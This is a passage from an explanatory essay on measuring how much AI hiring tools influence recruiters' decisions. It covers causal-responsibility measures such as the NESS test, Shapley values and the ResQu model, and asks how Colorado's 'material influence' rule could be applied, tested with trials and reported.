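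The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from work by Hart and Honoré, avoids this result. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome but would not have been without that event. Each tool's advice was enough by itself, so each is a cause. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that structural equations, which describe how each event depends on others, can supply the definition.

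Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* bases its definition of a cause on such equations. The test is whether the outcome would depend on an event under some suitable change to the circumstances. If the written-test tool had approved the applicant, the rejection would have depended on the hiring tool, so the hiring tool's advice is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the written-test tool's. Halpern's stricter 2015 version allows other facts to be held as they actually were but not changed, so neither tool's advice is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

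Two further methods give each tool a number. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility as

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five votes have to change before any remaining vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win it is 1. In the hiring case one thing has to change, namely the other tool's advice, so each tool's responsibility is 1/2.

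The Shapley value began in economics as a way to divide a joint profit fairly, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). To calculate it here, one adds the tools' negative advice one piece at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each tool adds. In each order, the first tool brings about the rejection and the second adds nothing. Each tool comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

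The table compares this case with one in which the recruiter rejects applicants only if both tools advise against them:

| Method | Either tool is enough | Rejection requires both tools |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| NESS test | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl's definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 version | Each is part of a cause | Each is a cause |
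| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Unlike degrees of responsibility, Shapley values usually add up to 1, so they divide the outcome among the tools. If an employer split one tool into ten components and rejected someone only if all ten gave negative advice, each component would have a Shapley value of 1/10 but a degree of responsibility of 1.

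### A case where the numbers rank tools differently

With three tools, the two methods can also give different answers about which tool matters most. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant if they fail a skills test, or if a CV tool and a personality tool both recommend rejection. One applicant fails the skills test, and the other two tools both recommend rejection.

The degree of responsibility is 1/2 for all three. The skills test would become decisive if the CV tool changed its advice. The CV tool and the personality tool would each become decisive if the applicant passed the skills test.

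To calculate the Shapley values, we add the three results in each of the six possible orders. The skills test brings about the rejection in four of them, all except the two where it comes last. The CV tool and the personality tool do so in one order each. The Shapley value is therefore 2/3 for the skills test and 1/6 for each of the other two tools. Baier, Funke and Majumdar get the same three shares in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) for an example about prison guards who could each have helped to prevent a death.

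The measures give different results because changing the skills test along with either the CV tool or the personality tool would have saved the applicant. The skills test is therefore part of two causes, while each of the other tools is part of only one. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that Chockler and Halpern's measure ignores how many such causes an agent takes part in, although this number is evidence of the agent's power over the outcome. The Shapley value therefore seems more useful here for an employer deciding which tool to fix.

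Neither number is the probability that a tool changed the result, and in this case no single tool did. Both methods also require knowing the rule that turns the tools' advice into a decision. Engineers can find that rule for a chain of software by replaying the chain with each combination of outputs, but a recruiter may not follow a fixed rule.

Responsibility in this causal sense also differs from blame. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) criticise methods based on Shapley values and actual causation for putting disproportionate blame on whoever contributes most, and propose accounting for what each participant could be expected to know. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible. If one rifle in a firing squad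 of ten is loaded and nobody knows which, the person with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

### When the filter gets there first

The employer's filter rejected 3,000 applicants, about 240 of whom would otherwise have had an interview. By the but-for test, the filter did not cause the other 2,760 or so rejections, because the recruiter would have rejected those people anyway.

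Yet the filter, not the recruiter, rejected the 3,000 applications. Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, but most people say Suzy broke the bottle. Halpern's 2015 definition of causation gives the same answer because it holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. If we also hold fixed the fact that the recruiter never rejected an application, the filter caused all 3,000 rejections.

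Baier and colleagues are less willing to treat timing as decisive. They argue that if two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, the law would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. The comparison doesn't fit the filter well, since both assassins fired but the recruiter did nothing. Still, it shows that the answer depends on which facts a model includes. A model that includes only what the filter and the recruiter would each have decided can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Halpern and Pearl accept that their definition gives answers only relative to a model, and they regard this as an advantage.

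### Measuring the human's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the question from the human side. They measure how much of the final decision one could not have predicted from the AI output:

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Let Y be the AI output and Z the final decision. H(Z) is the entropy of the decision, a measure of uncertainty that equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible decision. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains given the output. The ratio H(Z | Y) / H(Z) is 0 if the output determines the decision and 1 if the two are unrelated.

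In the hiring example, with the invented split above, the recruiter rejects 660 applicants and invites 340, which gives an entropy of 0.925 bits. The recruiter follows the AI's recommendation 90% of the time, so 0.469 bits remain once the recommendation is known. The recruiter's responsibility is 0.469/0.925 = 51%.

The same calculation gives 0.625/0.971 = 64% for the cases where the recommendation was hidden. But a recruiter who can't see the advice makes the whole decision, so the recruiter's causal share should be 100%. Like the agreement rate, the measure counts agreement as the tool's influence when it comes from the recruiter and the tool assessing the same application.

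*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in the laboratory. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A system advised them with a red or green light. The task was easier for half of the students, and every student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate system. The model's predictions assume that people use the system as well as possible.

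| Student | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when a weak inspector had a good system. Students in that position overestimated themselves and would have done better by simply obeying the light, so a larger human share is not always an improvement.

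The measure is an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to answer the applicant's question. Douer and Meyer chose an average deliberately. They rejected the 1/(N + 1) formula for their own purpose because it describes one known set of past actions, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute in future.

### What a truthful notice could say

Under Colorado's notice duty, an employer with the trial results above could truthfully write to an applicant whom the tool advised against:

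> An automated tool advised us not to interview you. A recruiter saw this advice, read your application and rejected it. Based on a trial, we estimate that between 10% and 21% of applicants rejected this way would have been interviewed if the recruiter had not seen the advice. We cannot tell whether you are one of them.

The range of 10% to 21% is the probability that the advice changed the result. It does not measure how responsibility divides between the tool and the recruiter, so the notice should not say that the tool was "10% to 21% responsible". The notice also should not say that the tool "did not affect" the decision just because a human made it. If the employer knows that the applicant was a close case, quoting the lower range for all rejections would be misleading.

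Sometimes the employer can be more definite. If the records show that the recruiter rejected the applicant before the tool produced its advice, or that the applicant lacked a licence the employer requires of everyone, the employer can state in the notice that the advice did not change the result. For the 3,000 people the filter removed, the employer can state that software rejected the application and nobody read it. This is true of all of them, although only about 8% would have had an interview without the filter.

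When two AI tools advised against the same applicant, the notice needs to mention both. Otherwise, an employer could describe each tool separately and correctly say that removing it alone would have made no difference. The applicant would conclude that AI had nothing to do with the rejection, even though they would have got an interview if neither tool had been used.

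## Deciding how much influence is material, and reporting it

Under Colorado's statute, an employer owes a rejected applicant a notice only if the tool materially influenced the decision. An experiment can measure the influence, but someone still has to decide how large it must be to count as material. Two people can agree that the recommendation in the hiring example adds 6 percentage points and still disagree about whether that justifies a notice and a human review for each rejected applicant, since one may care more about lost interviews and the other about the cost of the reviews.

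None of the laws described earlier sets a numerical threshold. The two standards that the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August depended on whether an output's role was "trifling" or "substantial". Six points seems more than trifling but may be less than substantial.

### Where to draw the line

The table applies four possible lines to the recommendation in the hiring example:

| Possible line | Is the influence material? | Main weakness |
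|---|---|---|
| Any detectable effect | Yes, because the 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.2 points excludes zero | The answer depends on the size of the trial |
| A 5-point rise in agreement | Undecided, because the interval includes 5 | It ignores how many people the tool affects, and how badly |
| 5% of applicants lose an interview because of the tool | Undecided; the best estimate is 6% to 16% | A trial gives only a range |
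| The harm to those applicants justifies the cost of the duty | It depends on the value of each | Someone has to choose the values |

With 500 applications in each group, an employer has an 80% chance of detecting an influence of about 6 points. With 50,000 in each group, it has the same chance of detecting an influence of 0.6 points. If any detectable effect counted as material, tiny effects would trigger duties for large employers, and an employer could avoid the duties by running a small trial.

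A fixed threshold in percentage points doesn't account for the number of applicants. A 5-point threshold would flag a 6-point change at a company with 50 applicants, which is a net change of three decisions, but not a 4-point change at a company with 100,000 applicants, which is a net change of 4,000.

Counting the people who lose out is closer to the purpose of a notice. Using the split from the last section, between 60 and 130 applicants lost an interview because the tool advised against one. Up to 30 more may have lost one because the recruiter reacted against a favourable recommendation. The total is 6% to 16% of the 1,000 applicants, although the lower end could be about 2% after allowing for chance. A threshold based on this count would also exempt tools that mostly help people. In the Utah bail trial, the risk assessment also raised agreement by 6 points, but largely by leading judges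 to release more people.

A reported percentage also needs a stated denominator. About 240 people miss out on an interview because of the filter. They are 6% of all 4,000 applicants, 8% of the 3,000 the filter removed, and 41% of the 580 the recruiter would have invited without it.

The stakes can supply a number if someone is willing to put a value on them. Suppose that a notice and any review that follows cost $20 per rejected applicant on average. They are worth $400 to someone whose rejection the tool caused, and nothing to anyone else. The duty is then worth its cost if the tool caused more than

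20 / 400 = 5%

of the rejections. Among applicants rejected in line with the tool's advice, the estimated share was 9.5% to 20.6%, so the duty would be worthwhile. If the notice were worth only $100, the line would be 20% and the answer would be unclear. For a decision about someone's home, the notice might be worth $4,000, and the line would fall to 0.5%. A single line for every kind of decision is therefore hard to defend. Colorado's rules cover job applications but also, as PYMNTS reported, loan servicing and debt collection.

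Another test is whether removing the output would leave the outcome unchanged "in the substantial majority of cases". CCIA, the technology industry association, suggested it to Colorado as one of several indicators. In the hiring example, between 74% and 94% of decisions would stay the same without the recommendation. Its influence is immaterial if a substantial majority means two-thirds, but may be material if it means 80%. The test is also lenient towards filters, because most of the people they remove would have been rejected anyway. Without the employer's filter, 92% of the people it rejected would still be rejected. CCIA also treats narrowing a person's options as potentially material, so its indicators can conflict.

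### Applying a 5-point line

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold for material influence at 5 points. The trial's interval of 1.8 to 10.2 points includes 5, so the trial can't show whether the influence is material. If the true influence is 6 points, the employer would need about 13,900 applications in each group for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 5. The Utah trial had nearly 10,000 cases in total, and its interval of roughly 4 to 8 points also includes 5.

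The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator has to show that the influence is above 5 points, the employer avoids the duty. If the employer has to show that it is below 5, the duty applies. The regulator could instead use the best estimate, but a repeat of the same trial would give an estimate below 5 about a third of the time.

### Showing that an influence is small

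If an employer's trial finds "no significant effect", that doesn't show the tool's influence is immaterial, because a small trial can easily miss a large effect. If a tool adds 6 points and the trial has only 100 applications in each group, the result will fail to reach significance about three-quarters of the time.

An equivalence test avoids this problem. The employer chooses a margin in advance, here 5 points, and starts from the assumption that the influence is at least that large. It then needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. Suppose that the tool has no effect and agreement is 85% in both groups. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of applications needed in each group is

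(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 630.

With that many applications, the employer passes if the measured rise is below about 1.7 points. A careless or undersized trial now makes the employer less likely to pass, because it widens the interval. If the tool really adds 2 points, the employer needs about 1,650 applications in each group for the same chance of passing.

This test rules out only a rise in agreement. Recruiters might also react against the tool, and ruling out a change of 5 points in either direction takes about 874 applications in each group. Even then, changes toward and away from the recommendation can cancel out. If agreement is exactly 85% with and without the recommendation, the tool could still have changed anywhere from 0% to 30% of decisions.

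A result can also lack statistical significance and still rule out a 5-point influence. In the trial of AI feedback for peer reviewers, for example, the interval for the effect on acceptance included zero but had an upper limit of about 3.3 points.

### Who should have to prove it

Colorado puts the burden on employers. According to a law firm that Staney quotes, an employer can't rebut the presumption merely by pointing out that a person took the decision.

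Business groups wanted a narrower presumption. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that presuming influence whenever the output matches the decision "penalizes accuracy". The better the tool, the more often a competent recruiter will independently reach the same conclusion. The hiring example supports this objection, since at least 740 of the 900 matches would have happened without the recommendation. According to Staney, the adopted rules drop the requirement for a match. This answers the complaint about accuracy but broadens the presumption.

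Crenshaw also argued that the presumption removes the incentive to have a human review decisions. This argument seems weaker, because the main way to rebut the presumption is to show that a human did review the decision.

Cost is another concern. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) warns that small businesses might have to give up AI tools or leave the Colorado market. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing also objected to possible conflicts with existing laws and to the tight timetable. CCIA added that if routine matters such as shift assignments trigger notices and reviews, companies will have fewer resources for people who lose a job or an opportunity.

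The business groups asked for objective signs of human involvement instead. Crenshaw's list includes the authority to consider other factors and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. CCIA's includes whether the decision-maker can disregard the output without professional consequences. Such signs would make the law more predictable. Without them, CCIA fears, companies acting in good faith will reach different conclusions about whether the law covers them. But none of these signs shows what the decision-maker would have done without the output.

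SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the state to accept that automatically selecting cases for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is true only if reviewers treat the selected cases like any others. The British managers who merely glanced at candidates with a red rating did not treat them like other candidates. A company could test the claim by sending a random half of the selected cases to reviewers without revealing that the system had selected them.

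Consumer and privacy groups thought the rules were too weak. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, asked the state to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" that the statute might create, and complained that harm to Coloradans often occurs inside a corporate "black box" (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). In October, EPIC called the draft rules a positive step but said companies could use some provisions to evade responsibility.

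As the "black box" complaint suggests, the best reason for a presumption may be that the employer controls the evidence. A rejected applicant can't see the recommendation or how the recruiter decided other cases, and only the employer can test influence by withholding recommendations at random. If applicants or the attorney general had to prove influence, the employers that kept the fewest records would be the hardest to hold liable.

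### Presumption or measurement

A presumption is much easier to apply than a trial. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits, and an employer with 60 applicants a year would need 21 years to collect the 1,260 applications for an equivalence test. But a presumption can create a lot of work once it applies. According to Staney, an employer that receives a request for human review has to confirm it within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI. In the hiring example, the employer might have to notify all 660 rejected applicants, although at most 160 of them missed an interview because of the recommendation.

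A presumption can also be applied from the first day, whereas a withholding trial needs real decisions, and there are none yet when a provider has to classify its system under the EU's AI Act. A vendor can test its tool on invented applications before selling it, but the result may not hold for customers whose recruiters have less time or trust the tool more than the test participants did.

Employers can get around both. A presumption depends on facts that are fairly easy to check, such as whether the recruiter saw a score, but an employer can rearrange those facts. The law firm Proskauer tells employers to consider whether to make changes so that their tools don't "materially influence" decisions. Some changes would reduce the tool's influence, such as having recruiters record a decision before they see the score. Others might change only its form, such as replacing "do not interview" with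 a summary that dwells on the applicant's weaknesses. A withholding trial before and after the change would show whether the tool's influence had fallen.

A sensible compromise would presume influence but let employers rebut the presumption with an equivalence test. The regulator would approve the margin, the cases and the comparison condition beforehand. Large employers could then avoid duties for tools that hardly affect decisions, and small ones could rely on records of their human review. Colorado's adopted list of evidence, as Staney describes it, does not include such a test.

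### How a measurement can mislead

An employer that wants a low figure has several ways to get one, and can also make most of these mistakes by accident. (The figures for coaching, splitting and comparison are invented.)

| Problem | What happens in the hiring example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An easy case mix | The trial has half the usual share of close cases, so the measured influence is 3 points instead of 6 | Close cases are rarer in the trial than in an ordinary month |
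| Coached reviewers | Managers tell recruiters to question the tool during the trial, so agreement with visible recommendations is 86% and the influence 2 points | Agreement was higher before the trial, or rises again afterwards |
| A split system | The employer tests a score, a ranking and a summary separately, and each adds 3 points | Hiding all three at once has a much larger effect |
| A favourable comparison condition | The employer hides the recommendation but leaves the score visible, so agreement in the hidden group is 89% and the influence 1 point | Screenshots show what recruiters could still see |
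| A stale result | The vendor updates the model after the trial | The version in use differs from the version tested |

The measured influence depends on the mix of cases, because a recommendation has the most influence on close ones. In the last section's example, all 60 net changes came from the 180 close cases, which were 18% of the applications. The recommendation raised agreement by 33 points in those cases, and so by 6 points overall. If only 9% of the trial's cases had been close, the overall increase would have been 3 points, well below the materiality threshold. An auditor who knows the share of close cases in both the trial and actual use can correct for the difference.

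After an update, the employer can run the old and new versions on the same stored applications. If only 30 of 1,000 recommendations differ, the update can directly change at most 30 decisions, and the old trial is probably still a fair guide. If 200 differ, the employer needs a new trial. Even a small update can matter if it changes how much recruiters trust the tool, so the employer should also track the agreement rate.

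Rules can encourage misleading figures. According to Crenshaw, the August draft treated a full reversal after a human review as a sign that the review was meaningful. An employer could then reverse a few unimportant decisions to make its reviews look genuine.

Selective publication is harder to spot. If the true influence is 6 points and an employer runs four trials with 500 applications in each group, the lowest of the four estimates will be below 5 points nearly 80% of the time. The employer should therefore register each trial before it starts and report every result.

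### A report form

A short standard form would make these problems easier to see. Employers may have to tell applicants some of this information anyway. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft required them to give the tool's version number, if it had one, and to describe the role of any human reviewers and other automated systems. The draft also required developers to provide instructions for monitoring a tool, including with aggregate data where appropriate, so a vendor could supply a blank form with its product.

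The form can't replace an individual explanation. Crenshaw objected that, under the August draft, an employer would break the rules if it could not explain how the tool had influenced a decision.

Here is the form for the hiring example. The version, dates and checks are invented, and the results by type of advice use the split from the last section.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final decision | Whether to invite an applicant to an interview |
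| AI output | A recommendation for or against an interview |
| Version tested | 4.1, unchanged during the trial |
| Decision-maker | One recruiter, who sees the full application and can overrule the tool |
| Comparison condition | The same screen with no recommendation, score or ranking |
| Method | Withholding trial, March to April 2026; software chose 500 of 1,000 applications at random and hid the recommendation |
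| Agreement rate | 90% with the recommendation, 84% without it |
| Influence | +6 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.2) |
| Influence by type of advice | Against an interview: +8.6 points (3.4 to 13.7). For an interview: 0 points (−6.8 to 6.8) |
| Share of decisions changed | 6% to 26%, if the measured rates are exact |
| Applicants who lost an interview because of the recommendation | 60 to 160 per 1,000, if the measured rates are exact |
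| Line set before the trial | 5 points |
| Finding | Undecided; the employer treats the influence as material and sends notices |
| Earlier AI steps | A filter removed 3,000 other applications, which nobody read; about 240 of those applicants (150 to 330) would otherwise have had an interview |
| Checks | Agreement was also 90% in the month before the trial; close cases were 18% of applications in both periods; this is the only trial of version 4.1 |
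| Not measured | Whether the tool changed a particular applicant's result; whether it improved decisions; habits learned from earlier recommendations; the recruiter's use of other AI tools |
| Repeat the trial | After any significant change to the tool or the recruiter's work, and by April 2027 at the latest |
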